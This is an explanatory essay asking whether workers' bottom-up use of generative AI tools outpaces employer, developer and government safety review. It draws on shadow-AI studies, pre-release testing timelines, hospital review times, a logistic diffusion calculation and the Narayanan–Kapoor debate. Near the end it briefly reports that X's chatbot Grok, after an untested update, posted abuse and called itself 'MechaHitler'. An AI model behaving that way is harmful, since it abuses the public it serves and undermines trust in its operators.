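# Does individual uptake of AI outrun safety review?

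## Which uptake, and which review

Generative AI tools, which produce text, code or images on request, are available to the public through websites and phone apps. A person can open an account in minutes, often for free. Their employer may need weeks or months to decide whether staff may use the same tool, and governments that want to test the underlying model follow their own timetables. People who work on AI governance disagree about whether individual uptake regularly outpaces safety review. They also disagree about whether uptake leads AI companies to release systems too early, or whether the companies would have made the same decisions anyway.

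Suppose a company launches a free chatbot on a Monday, and that afternoon an employee at an accountancy firm pastes a client's contract into it and asks for a summary. The firm's security and legal staff don't decide on the tool until months later, long after the contract has reached another company's servers. *ChatGPT does not know your client* (Fatchett, 2026) describes a similar exposure among British financial advisers, where most firms have an AI policy or are considering one, but far fewer have asked what happens when an adviser copies confidential client information into a public tool.

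A Beijing court recently ruled on a dispute of this kind. In July 2024 Ms Wu, who worked in an insurance company's legal department, uploaded a spreadsheet summarising the company's audit problems to an outside AI platform to help prepare slides. The company dismissed her a month later for a serious breach of its rules. It had confidentiality agreements and security policies, but *员工用AI辅助办公被辞退* (Hu, 2026) reports that none of them forbade outside AI tools and that the company had given no training on the subject. China National Radio's *法治在线* (2026) reports that her managers had even recommended such tools. The court held the dismissal unlawful, and the company lost its appeal. Wu's file was internal, not a client's, and nothing suggests that the platform was new that day. The order of events is still the same as in the Monday case, since the company punished a use of AI it had never made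 a rule about.

### Terms for uptake

Bottom-up adoption means that individuals start using a tool on their own initiative, before or without a decision by their organisation. Because AI tools are cheap and easy to use, workers can in principle get them without their employer's help, as *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, points out. The study adds that workers have less room to do this where management, production processes or regulation tightly prescribe their jobs.

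Shadow AI is the use of AI tools at work without the employer's approval. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of managers at 27 Australian energy, water and communications operators, defines it in almost the same way. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) uses a definition from earlier work that also calls it a "sociotechnical governance failure". The plain definition is preferable because it leaves open whether governance has failed, which is part of what needs settling.

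Shadow AI and bottom-up adoption overlap but are not the same. A freelance translator who takes up a chatbot adopts it bottom-up, with no employer to ask. An employee who keeps using a chatbot after the employer has examined and banned it engages in shadow AI, but that use follows a review. Counts of shadow AI therefore cannot show on their own that use preceded review. Surveys that compare workers with their organisations have a similar weakness. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), 86% of respondents in education in the EU used AI, while 22% said that their organisation had adopted it. The gap is consistent with workers adopting AI first, which is the interpretation given in the study, but figures from a single point in time cannot show when workers or their organisations adopted it.

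Adoption is one person's or one firm's decision to use a technology, and diffusion is its spread through a society. Some measures of diffusion count the share of people who use a tool, which economists call the extensive margin. Others count how often people use it and for how much of their work, which is the intensive margin. The two can differ widely. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) estimates that 62% of Americans were using generative AI in May 2026, but only about a quarter of those users did so every day. Among firms, too, *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) concludes from ChatGPT data that "adoption is only the beginning of deployment". Which measure matters depends on the harm. Someone can disclose a contract by pasting it into a chatbot once, but a firm comes to depend on a chatbot's mistaken advice only through repeated use.

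### The reviews a tool may pass

The developer tests a model first, looking for capabilities that could do serious damage and checking whether its safeguards hold. Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Such policies set thresholds for abilities such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research. It is hard to say how long testing usually takes, because companies disclose this unevenly. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 about seven months before its release in March 2023, and to probe GPT-4o about two and a half months before its release. Both figures come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by the blogger miclchen, who compiled them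 with an AI model's help and spot-checked the result.

Outside testers come next, if the developer invites them, and they too look mainly for dangerous capabilities. They include METR, the non-profit Apollo Research, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US government's testing centre, CAISI. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, CAISI has completed more than 40 assessments, and developers sometimes give it versions of their models with weakened safeguards so that it can test for national-security risks.

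The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. The windows miclchen lists for models since 2025 range from three working days for the British institute's work on Claude Opus 4.6 to about four weeks for METR's access to GPT-5. Many developers publish no duration, so this range may not be typical.

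*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that access remains largely at the developer's discretion. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the British institute cannot compel a company to share a model. The institute also depends on Washington's goodwill. The Trump administration had asked American developers to withhold unreleased models from it and dropped that request only in October 2026, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The American arrangement is also voluntary, since the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), offers the government up to 30 days with a model but creates no licensing power.

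Pre-release evaluation covers all tests of a model's capabilities and safeguards, by its developer or by outsiders, before customers get it. What these tests can find depends on how much time and access the testers have. Testers with "black-box" access can send prompts and read the answers, while those with "white-box" access can also inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it. Charnock and colleagues argue that in three weeks or less, testers can catch obvious faults but usually lack the time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. A model may therefore complete its evaluation with a dangerous capability that testers would have found given more time.

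After a tool is released, an institution that wants to use it does its own institutional review. This covers security, privacy and legal exposure, and in hospitals also clinical safety. The 25-member review committee at CommonSpirit, an American hospital group, includes technology, clinical, ethics and finance staff, among others, and has turned down 17 proposed uses, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026). Another group, Intermountain Health, aims to go from idea to decision in 30 days.

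Measured times can be much longer than that target. *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* followed the introduction of software that detects spinal fractures at five hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The hospitals' information-governance staff, who check how patient data is handled, gave their approval 5 to 13 months after the contract was signed. At the sites that continued, the software analysed its first patient scan 7 to 12 months after that approval. An NHS programme for chest imaging expected contracts by November 2023, but the three hospital networks that *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* examined closely signed theirs between March and September 2024. Some of these delays came from waiting for suppliers and scarce IT staff, so they overstate the time spent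 on safety. Hospitals must also connect this software to their own systems, which a browser-based chatbot does not require.

Sector regulators review some products for particular purposes, and they review medical devices before hospitals do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the three main routes: a maker may show that a device is equivalent to one already on the market, seek a new classification for a novel device of low to moderate risk, or prove that a high-risk device is safe and effective. For AI devices up to 2024, the median review took 134 days by the first route, 264 by the second and 349 by the third, according to *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*,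 although only four devices took the third. For 2024 alone, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports an overall median of 162 days and a range from 23 to 887. When a doctor types a patient's symptoms into a general-purpose chatbot, the chatbot has usually not been through any such review.

Law tends to come last and to take years. Legislatures set duties for developers and users, and courts later decide who broke them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes how California was still implementing its frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, a year after passing it. In Wu's case, the first press reports of a final judgment came more than two years after the upload.

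### What uptake can and cannot outrun

A closed model runs on its developer's servers, and the public can use it only once the developer opens access. Demand alone therefore cannot put uptake ahead of the developer's own tests, or of any outside test the developer chooses to wait for. The same is true before release of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, but the developer cannot recall it afterwards.

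Some use does begin before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that a developer's own staff may use a model in risky ways before then and that thieves may steal it, but neither is public uptake. Testing can also continue after launch. Outside testers worked on GPT-4o until late June 2024, about six weeks after OpenAI released it, though some of that work may have been on features the company had not yet released. Even so, OpenAI chose the launch date, and if public demand affected the tests, it did so through that choice.

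A developer can also use staged deployment, releasing a model first to a few users and then to more, with a decision at each step. In a stage called trusted access, only vetted users may use the model or its most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos from the general public for months in 2026. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* cites that delay as an example of testing first and releasing later, and cautions against the strategy unless developers also delay development and their own internal use. Each stage limits public uptake, since use can grow only among the people the developer has admitted.

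The statement that uptake outruns safety review thus contains three separate claims:

- Claim (a): uptake precedes the institution's review.
- Claim (b): expected demand shortens the developer's or government's review.
- Claim (c): uptake carries a released model into uses that no review covered.

Claim (a) concerns the order of events inside an organisation, so testing it requires the dates of the first use and the decision. One Australian manager told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that people "were already using ChatGPT" when the organisation's policies arrived. This account supports (a) for that organisation, but is not evidence of how well OpenAI had tested the model.

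Claim (b) concerns cause, and it is harder to establish. A short test window does not prove it, because a company may hurry when a rival is about to launch, or test briefly because a model differs little from its predecessor. The evidence has to show that the window would have been longer had the company or government expected fewer users. A common complaint about speed concerns capabilities rather than uptake. The AI Security Institute writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress in AI capabilities has outpaced several practices for managing risk, which could be true even if the public took up new models slowly.

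Claim (c) concerns scope, and it can be true even when the employer reviewed the tool in time. Another Australian manager described staff who used approved technology, with data they were allowed to see, "in ways that hadn't been assessed or approved". Sometimes the supplier is responsible. *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) reports that hospitals send new AI products to a committee, but not AI that switches on inside the business software they already run. Such cases show a gap in review, but they count towards (c) only to the extent that people use the new feature.

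The Monday employee's case is an instance of (a). It may also be an instance of (c), if nobody had checked how the chatbot's owner stores confidential contracts. It isn't evidence for (b), because we can't tell from it why the company launched when it did.

### When a pattern is systematic

Striking cases are easy to find. *Detecting Shadow AI* recounts that Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch municipality of Eindhoven sampled its outgoing data traffic and found that staff had uploaded residents' personal data to public AI sites. It banned those sites on 23 October, and a later press report put the number of documents at more than 1,000 in a single month (Illingworth, 2026, *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?*). Together with Wu's case, these span three countries, three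 kinds of employer and three years. But all three became known because something went wrong, and a firm that examined a chatbot before any of its staff used it would not have made the news.

A pattern is systematic if it recurs across tools, sectors and years, in evidence that also counts the organisations where it did not occur. For (a), researchers would have to find use before review in most of the organisations they ask, including tightly regulated ones, and for more than one generation of tools. The Australian interviews partly meet this standard. Of the 27 operators, 26 reported shadow AI, and the one exception credited an early and thorough block. But the interviews cover one country and three sectors, and the researchers found their interviewees through professional networks. For (b), reviews would have to get shorter as expected demand rises, at several developers or governments,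 after accounting for competition and for how new each model is. For (c), researchers would have to compare what people do with a tool against the uses its reviewers examined, and find that a substantial share of use falls outside the reviewed uses in one sector after another.

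## The case that individual uptake outruns safety review

People who believe that uptake regularly outruns review expect more cases like those of Samsung, Eindhoven and Ms Wu's employer, though each of these may have been bad luck. They argue that one person can start using a tool alone and in minutes, while a review needs several people, evidence about the tool and a decision that somebody will answer for. If they are right, the gap will reopen with every new tool. The idea is older than chatbots, and its best-known versions are about governments.

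### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described a "dilemma of control" in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Society can easily change a technology while it is new, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify the change. By the time the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). One of his examples was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution that followed.

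A technology becomes hard to control because people come to depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how a technology, as it spreads, attracts groups with an interest in its survival, who then resist attempts to restrict it. Collingridge believed that technologies could still be controlled. Genus and Stirling point out that he proposed several remedies that later writers neglect, such as keeping alternative technologies available and limiting how much a society relies on any one of them.

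Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, studies a related difficulty called the "pacing problem". In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021), he defines it as what happens when a technology affects society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects evidence for it. Marchant's chapter contrasts the exponential growth of computing power and DNA sequencing with signs that legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower. He uses nanotechnology as an example of how long law can take. Around 2006 he heard experts insist that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, but in 2021 the United States still had no law specific to it.

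Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma as much the same, but they need different solutions. A faster legislature would ease the pacing problem but do little about the Collingridge dilemma, because legislators who act early still don't know what to forbid. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 describes a similar "evidence dilemma", according to Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*. Governments may expose citizens to harm by waiting, or write bad rules by acting without technical understanding. The pacing problem also doesn't settle whether to regulate early. An essay in Lawfare accepts that technology outpaces lawmakers but concludes that premature regulation does more damage than continued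 study.

The most prominent recent statement of this view is in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Its co-chairs, Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault, see "a field that is scaling faster than the systems around it can adapt". They cite a finding that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. That figure comes from a survey of people aged 18 to 64, and a different estimate in the same report puts use in the United States at 28.3%. The report's clearest contrast between users and institutions is in schools. More than 80% of American high-school and college students use AI for schoolwork, but only half of middle and high schools have an AI policy, and 6% of teachers call those policies clear.

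Collingridge and Marchant wrote about whole societies and their laws. To extend their argument to claim (a), that uptake precedes an institution's review, one has to show that an employer faces the same difficulty with its own staff, even though it can change its rules in an afternoon.

### How a tool gets ahead of its review

Most of the evidence for this step comes from security researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed 32 managers at the 27 Australian operators between December 2025 and April 2026 and asked why staff used unapproved AI tools.

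Organisations usually review new software when a department asks for the budget to buy it, because the purchase order brings in security and legal staff. Employees can use a free chatbot without a purchase order, and even a paid one costs little enough for them to subscribe privately. One Australian manager expected to "get rid of people's subscriptions" only once the organisation had its own tool.

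People also don't have to install new equipment. "Everybody has Gemini on their phone," another manager said of Google's chatbot. *AI Trust OS* (2026) points out that programmers can connect their employer's software to an outside model with one request to the model provider's programming interface, while the staff who should review and register that connection work by hand. The employer's list of the AI systems it runs is therefore always out of date.

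The person who decides to use the tool gets most of the benefit and bears little of the risk. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds this pattern in innovation generally, with benefits that tend to be immediate and private and harms that tend to be delayed and shared. An employee who summarises a contract with a chatbot saves an hour that day. If the contract leaks, the client and the employer suffer, perhaps much later.

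*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a worker can gain from AI without anyone else's cooperation. In a randomised trial of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, half the workers received Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant built into Office programs. Those who used it in at least half of the weeks cut their time on email by 31%, but their time in meetings, which depends on colleagues, did not change. Copilot was approved in this trial, so the result concerns workers' motive for taking up AI, not unapproved use.

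Official tools often arrive late or in small numbers. ChatGPT had been public for nearly a year when the Copilot trial began, and Microsoft would sell each firm only 300 licences, enough for a small fraction of the firm's Office users. Some of the Australian operators plan their spending in five-year cycles, and one manager said that some of the organisation's databases dated from the 1980s. When approved tools could not handle the data, staff looked for other tools.

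Delay was sometimes deliberate, however. One manager said of public AI tools that "we'll probably block it after we've given them a corporate-sanctioned version". This organisation knew about the unapproved use and let it continue because it valued the work. Staff still adopted the tools before the review, but managers there were not trying to stop them.

Managers cannot make that choice about AI use they don't know about. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 61% of employees had avoided revealing when they used AI at work. Some technically skilled staff at the Australian operators built their own systems for searching documents with AI, and their security teams found out only when the builders wanted to share them. Several managers feared that a ban would push staff to use AI on personal phones, where, one said, "we can't see it at all".

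Meanwhile people get used to the tool. A manager whose policies arrived after staff had started using ChatGPT said that "the inertia of that has continued". Operators that later supplied an approved tool, usually Copilot, found that it reduced the use of public chatbots but did not end it, particularly where staff thought the approved tool did less. Collingridge's dilemma does apply inside a single employer. A reviewer who could have refused a tool in its first week and disappointed a few enthusiasts has to take it away, a year later, from people who have reorganised their work around it.

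Finally, suppliers can add AI to software that the employer has already approved. Managers described suppliers who switched on AI features in an update and mentioned them, if at all, "in small text". Employees then tried the new features because they were there. Suppliers could also replace the model behind a feature without notice. These cases support claim (c) but not claim (a), since the employer had already reviewed the product.

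The interviews are good evidence of why unapproved use begins and persists, but weaker evidence of how much of it there is, because the senior managers interviewed could only partly see what their staff were doing. The use they described was also mild, with people typing questions into a chatbot and reading the answers. None of the managers reported unapproved AI agents, which take actions on a computer or account, although one such agent, OpenClaw, spread among individual users within weeks.

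### The arithmetic of the race

The mechanism explains why uptake starts first. The speeds of uptake and review determine how far uptake gets before the review ends, and a simple diffusion model can combine them.

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow at first because few people have the tool to show to others, fastest when about half have it, and slow again as the remaining non-users run out. The logistic curve is the standard mathematical form. If s is the share of people who use the tool and r is a constant rate, then

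ds/dt = r × s × (1 − s)

It is easier to work with the odds of use, s/(1 − s), which compare users with non-users. Dividing both sides of the equation by s(1 − s) shows that the logarithm of the odds rises at the constant rate r. The odds therefore double at a fixed interval, d = ln 2 / r. If a review takes a time T,

odds at the end = odds at the start × 2^(T/d)

While few people use the tool, the odds nearly equal the share, so d is also roughly the time it takes the number of users to double. Later, the odds keep doubling, but the number of users grows more slowly.

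In a hypothetical hospital with 3,000 staff, 2%, or 60 people, use a chatbot on the day the chatbot's review begins. The odds that a staff member uses it are then 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. If the odds double every two months, a nine-month review spans four and a half doublings, which multiply the odds by 22.6 to about 0.46. That is a share of 0.46/1.46, or about 32% of staff, some 950 people. A three-month review spans one and a half doublings and ends with about 5.5%, or 160 people, so the nine-month review ends with nearly six times as many users.

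With the same 2% at the start, other doubling times give these results:

| Odds double every | Share after a three-month review | Share after a nine-month review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 14% | 91% |
| 2 months | 5.5% | 32% |
| 4 months | 3.3% | 8.8% |
| 6 months | 2.8% | 5.5% |

Only the ratio of T to d matters. A nine-month review of a tool whose odds of use double every six months ends with 5.5% of staff using it, the same share as a three-month review of a tool whose odds double every two months. The hospital has little influence over d, which depends on the tool and on how staff talk about it, but it can shorten T. It can also use the formula to find a deadline. If the odds double every two months, the hospital has just under five months to decide before 10% of staff use the chatbot.

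Real reviews fall on both sides of that deadline. If a review met Intermountain Health's 30-day target, under 3% of staff would be using the tool when it ended. The slowest of the British hospitals that introduced fracture-detection software took 13 months to approve the software's data handling, and in 13 months the share would reach 65%. Staff could not have started using the fracture software on their own, so only the length of that review applies to a chatbot.

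If the hospital blocks the chatbot on the first day and nobody bypasses the block, the share stays at or below 2% however long the review lasts. The one Australian operator that reported no shadow AI had blocked public tools soon after ChatGPT became popular. Even a partly effective ban that lengthens the doubling time from two months to four would limit the share to about 9% after nine months. But if people just use the chatbot on their own phones instead, the share reaches the same 32% and the hospital has no record of what they do.

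A good approved alternative works differently because it doesn't require people to give anything up. Suppose the hospital offers one after three months and every new user chooses it. Unapproved use then stays at 5.5%, even if total use later reaches 32%. But the hospital would have to review the alternative within those three months, which is hard if its reviews normally take nine. The Australian experience also suggests that some new users would still prefer the public tool.

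The formula also assumes that everyone will eventually use the tool. Dillon and colleagues found that weekly use of Copilot among workers who received it peaked at 55% when they first got access and settled at about 37%. If use in the imaginary hospital could never exceed 40%, and early growth were about as fast as before, use would be 22% rather than 32% when the nine-month review ended. The average worker with a licence used Copilot in 6.3% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another, and workers' firm predicted their use better than their industry or earlier working habits did. A doubling time from one hospital may therefore be badly wrong for another.

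This shows how fast a tool must spread, for a review of a given length, to have many users by the time the reviewers decide. It does not show that uptake actually outruns review.

### Harm is missing from the model

The view is weakest on harm, because the model's count of 950 users is the same whether they are correcting the grammar of a rota or entering patients' records. The damage depends on what users enter, how often, what the chatbot's owner does with it, and whether anybody checks the answers, so sixty careless users could easily do more damage than 950 careful ones.

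In the Australian interviews, unapproved use was nearly universal among the operators. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found no major incident, but they did find smaller ones. Staff at one organisation breached privacy by sharing code that contained personal information. Another organisation had more than 1,300 alerts in a month from software that checks for sensitive data leaving the network. Several managers played down such incidents, and one called them "real benign stuff".

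The researchers reply that this calm is itself a danger. Managers who see no harm relax their rules, and when nobody logs chatbot use, investigators may be unable to tell later whether it contributed to a mistake. Both points are reasonable and justify keeping better records, but they are not evidence of hidden harm. Showing that early uptake is dangerous still requires finding actual harm.

IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, which *Detecting Shadow AI* also cites, provides direct evidence of harm. It found that one organisation in five had suffered a breach because of shadow AI. Organisations with a lot of shadow AI also paid on average $670,000 more per breach, but this figure is harder to interpret, because an organisation that cannot control its staff's use of AI may have other security weaknesses that make breaches expensive. Stanford HAI counts 362 documented AI incidents in 2025, up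 from 233 in 2024, but that total is not limited to tools that people took up before a review.

The order of use and review also matters less when the harm is familiar. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that Collingridge's dilemma is real but not absolute, and that industrial countries have often controlled new technologies well when the way they caused harm was already familiar. Leaks of confidential files are a familiar harm, so an employer that has not yet examined any chatbot can still forbid staff to put client data into any outside service, provided that the rule is clearer than the ones Ms Wu's employer relied on.

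The same article finds control much harder when the risk depends on how people behave, or when a technology's capabilities are broad and poorly defined. Gradual reliance on a chatbot's mistaken advice fits that description. A nurse might check every answer in the first month and few of them by the sixth. A committee that examined the chatbot before anyone at the hospital used it would probably miss this change, however long the review took.

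## Three opposing views: slow adoption, developers' competition and learning from use

The hospital arithmetic was based on the assumption that a chatbot keeps spreading among staff until somebody stops it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that AI spreads slowly in dangerous work even when nobody bans it. A second objection is that uptake is fast, but the companies that build AI and the managers who buy it are responsible for the speed. OpenAI defends early release by arguing that some faults appear only when people use a system, so early use is a way of checking it.

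### Slow diffusion where mistakes are costly

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) divides technological change into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption and diffusion follow, and diffusion may require firms, habits and laws to change. Narayanan's slides of the same title apply the stages to programming, where a language model is an invention, a code editor with built-in AI is a product, and individuals who make simple apps with AI are early adopters.

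A technology that is invented quickly can still spread slowly, because different things limit the speed of each stage. Electricity did little to raise factories' productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came once owners had redesigned their buildings, production lines and jobs around electric power.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that the need for safety slows diffusion further where mistakes can do serious harm. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or which children are at risk of abuse. Most of these systems relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Few used more complex machine-learning methods, and none used transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this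 lag to the difficulty of testing. The more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee every condition that will arise in use.

Their main example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, developed the tool. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One cause was that the model relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In old records, a prescription is an excellent sign of sepsis because doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics. But a doctor who has prescribed them already suspects an infection and doesn't need the warning. The model lacked this sign for patients who had no prescription yet, who are the ones a warning could help.

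The case gives hospitals a good reason to adopt AI slowly, but it is weaker evidence that they do, since the tool was already in use on wards when its failure came to light. Self-driving cars are a better example of safety concerns slowing progress. Each version gathered data for the next, much as AlphaZero, a chess program, improved by playing against itself. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours, but the cars took more than two decades because engineers could not safely put a barely tested car on thousands of streets.

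Regulators enforce some of these limits. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the FDA's supervision of medical devices and the EU's AI Act, and they predict that slow diffusion "will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks". But Stanford Medicine (2025) describes large gaps in that protection. The FDA's authority does not cover administrative software, wellness apps or many of the programs that support doctors' decisions. A chatbot that offers mental-health support can reach millions of people before anyone has shown it is safe or accurate.

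A newer statement of the position, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), places greater demands on institutions. It charts how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks that delay its effects. Many heads of AI companies, and some of the industry's strongest critics, take only the power seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Others take only the bottlenecks seriously, treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and work to limit adoption. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously and find that few others do.

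Kapoor and colleagues still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they don't regard every slow institution as a safeguard. They agree that clinical trials hold up new cures more than drug discovery does, and they would then ask whether trials could be faster. A hospital's nine-month review of a chatbot is a similar bottleneck, and by their reasoning the hospital should find out which parts of the review make patients safer.

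### A general tool in a high-stakes job

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect very rapid progress in AI, replies that individuals can bypass institutions. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* lists what a hospital has to do before it can use a sepsis tool. The medical director meets the interested parties and makes an official decision, the hospital pays the supplier millions of dollars, technicians connect the tool to other systems, and doctors attend training. A doctor who types a treatment plan into ChatGPT and asks whether anything is missing can skip all these steps. The forecasters conclude that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious actors, although the boldest will determine the speed of adoption. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a summary of the debate that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, raises the possibility that bold early adopters will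 out-compete organisations that keep to the rules, which could put pressure on cautious organisations to follow.

*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors using unapproved AI tools despite strict regulation. It draws on a survey of 357 Swedish physicians who used AI at work, conducted in the winter of 2023–24. The survey did not ask about unapproved tools, but physicians brought them up anyway. They described using general-purpose chatbots, mainly ChatGPT, on their own accounts and devices. They consulted the chatbots as they would a colleague, for possible diagnoses or help with a rare case, and also used them for paperwork and messages to patients. EU law requires an assessment of software meant for clinical purposes, which ChatGPT had not had, and the physicians' employers had not bought or approved it.

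The Swedish study describes what doctors did but not how many did it, and the available counts vary widely. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In the American Medical Association's 2024 survey, about 12% said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. EMARKETER's *Unapproved AI use in hospitals grows as doctors seek faster workflows* reports a December 2025 survey by Wolters Kluwer Health, which sells to hospitals, of 518 American health workers and administrators. Of these, 17% admitted using an unapproved tool, and about one in ten had used one for direct patient care. One doctor's comment in Fierce Healthcare's *Most doctors are deep into AI adoption but dissatisfied with employers' approach* suggests a motive: "Hospital keeps saying 'We're evaluating AI tools' for the past two years."

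Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the point about doctors in their 2025 newsletter post *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that most tasks are mundane even in high-risk jobs, and that survey figures for doctors' use of AI include tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. They also defend asking a chatbot for a second opinion, because even an unreliable one can help catch a doctor's error. Malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation discourage doctors from leaving decisions to AI. According to EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but 'deskilling' is a top concern* (2026), the share of American physicians with at least one use for AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 72% in early 2026, and the average number of uses rose from 1.1 to 2.3. Those figures don't distinguish transcribing notes from deciding on treatment, so they don't count for or against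 the argument.

In the same post, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people have lost the time to learn that gradual access once gave them, because a developer can now offer a new capability to everyone at once. This matters more for safety review. When the internet was new, people typically tried it at work or at a friend's house and bought a computer years later, when prices had fallen. Narayanan and Kapoor insist that people still change their habits slowly. But employers have also lost the time they had to write their rules while households saved up for a computer.

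Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore be right about hospitals without refuting claim (a), that individuals adopt AI before their institution reviews it. A hospital may take decades to let AI make clinical decisions while its doctors start consulting a chatbot within a month of its release. The remaining disagreement is whether a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision. That depends on how carefully the doctor checks the chatbot's answers, including after many uses.

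### Developers and managers set the pace

People can use only the AI that developers have released, and at work they often use whatever a supplier or manager has provided. If developers, suppliers and managers determine how quickly AI spreads, individual uptake may accompany hasty releases without causing them.

The argument about competition between developers predates ChatGPT. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made it in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written when all three were at OpenAI. They start from the fact that a developer that tests thoroughly, studies a system's social effects and is willing to delay its release spends time and money that a careless rival saves. Delay is more damaging if the first company to market gains a lasting advantage, for instance because its users find switching a nuisance.

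In most industries, customers, courts and regulators give companies reasons to be careful. Askell and colleagues think these incentives are weaker in AI. Customers cannot easily judge the safety of a complex model, just as they cannot judge the software that flies an aircraft, so they can't reward the safer company. Some of the harm falls on people who never used the product, and a company that doesn't pay for that harm has little financial reason to prevent it. Each developer may then test less than it would like, even if all would prefer that everyone tested more.

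Askell and colleagues present their argument as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios in which being first is at least moderately valuable. They don't claim that a race is inevitable. A company that enters a market later can build on the leader's research, observe what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer, and some researchers find that late entrants often do better.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful, and cite self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as conservative about deployment, leads the field. Cruise moved more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe safety caused much of the difference. A car crash is easy to see, though, and a regulator can revoke a licence to drive on public roads, whereas a client whose contract leaks from a chatbot may never learn how it happened.

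Developers also change how people use AI after release. ChatGPT had offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, for nearly a year, but according to Narayanan and Kapoor fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Use of these models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switcher that picks the model for the user. In a worse case described by the AI Futures Project, the social network X updated its built-in chatbot, Grok, to what the forecasters call an untested version, which users had not asked for. For hours, Grok posted abuse and called itself "MechaHitler".

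A manager who buys an AI tool for the staff or orders them to use it has made the decision for them, whether or not the security department has seen the tool. Ms Wu's upload came before any rule, but her managers had reportedly recommended outside AI tools, so it may not have been entirely her own initiative. In the Copilot trial, where people worked predicted their use of the tool better than their earlier working habits did. Researchers who record only whether the security department approved a tool may therefore mistake a manager's instruction for a worker's choice.

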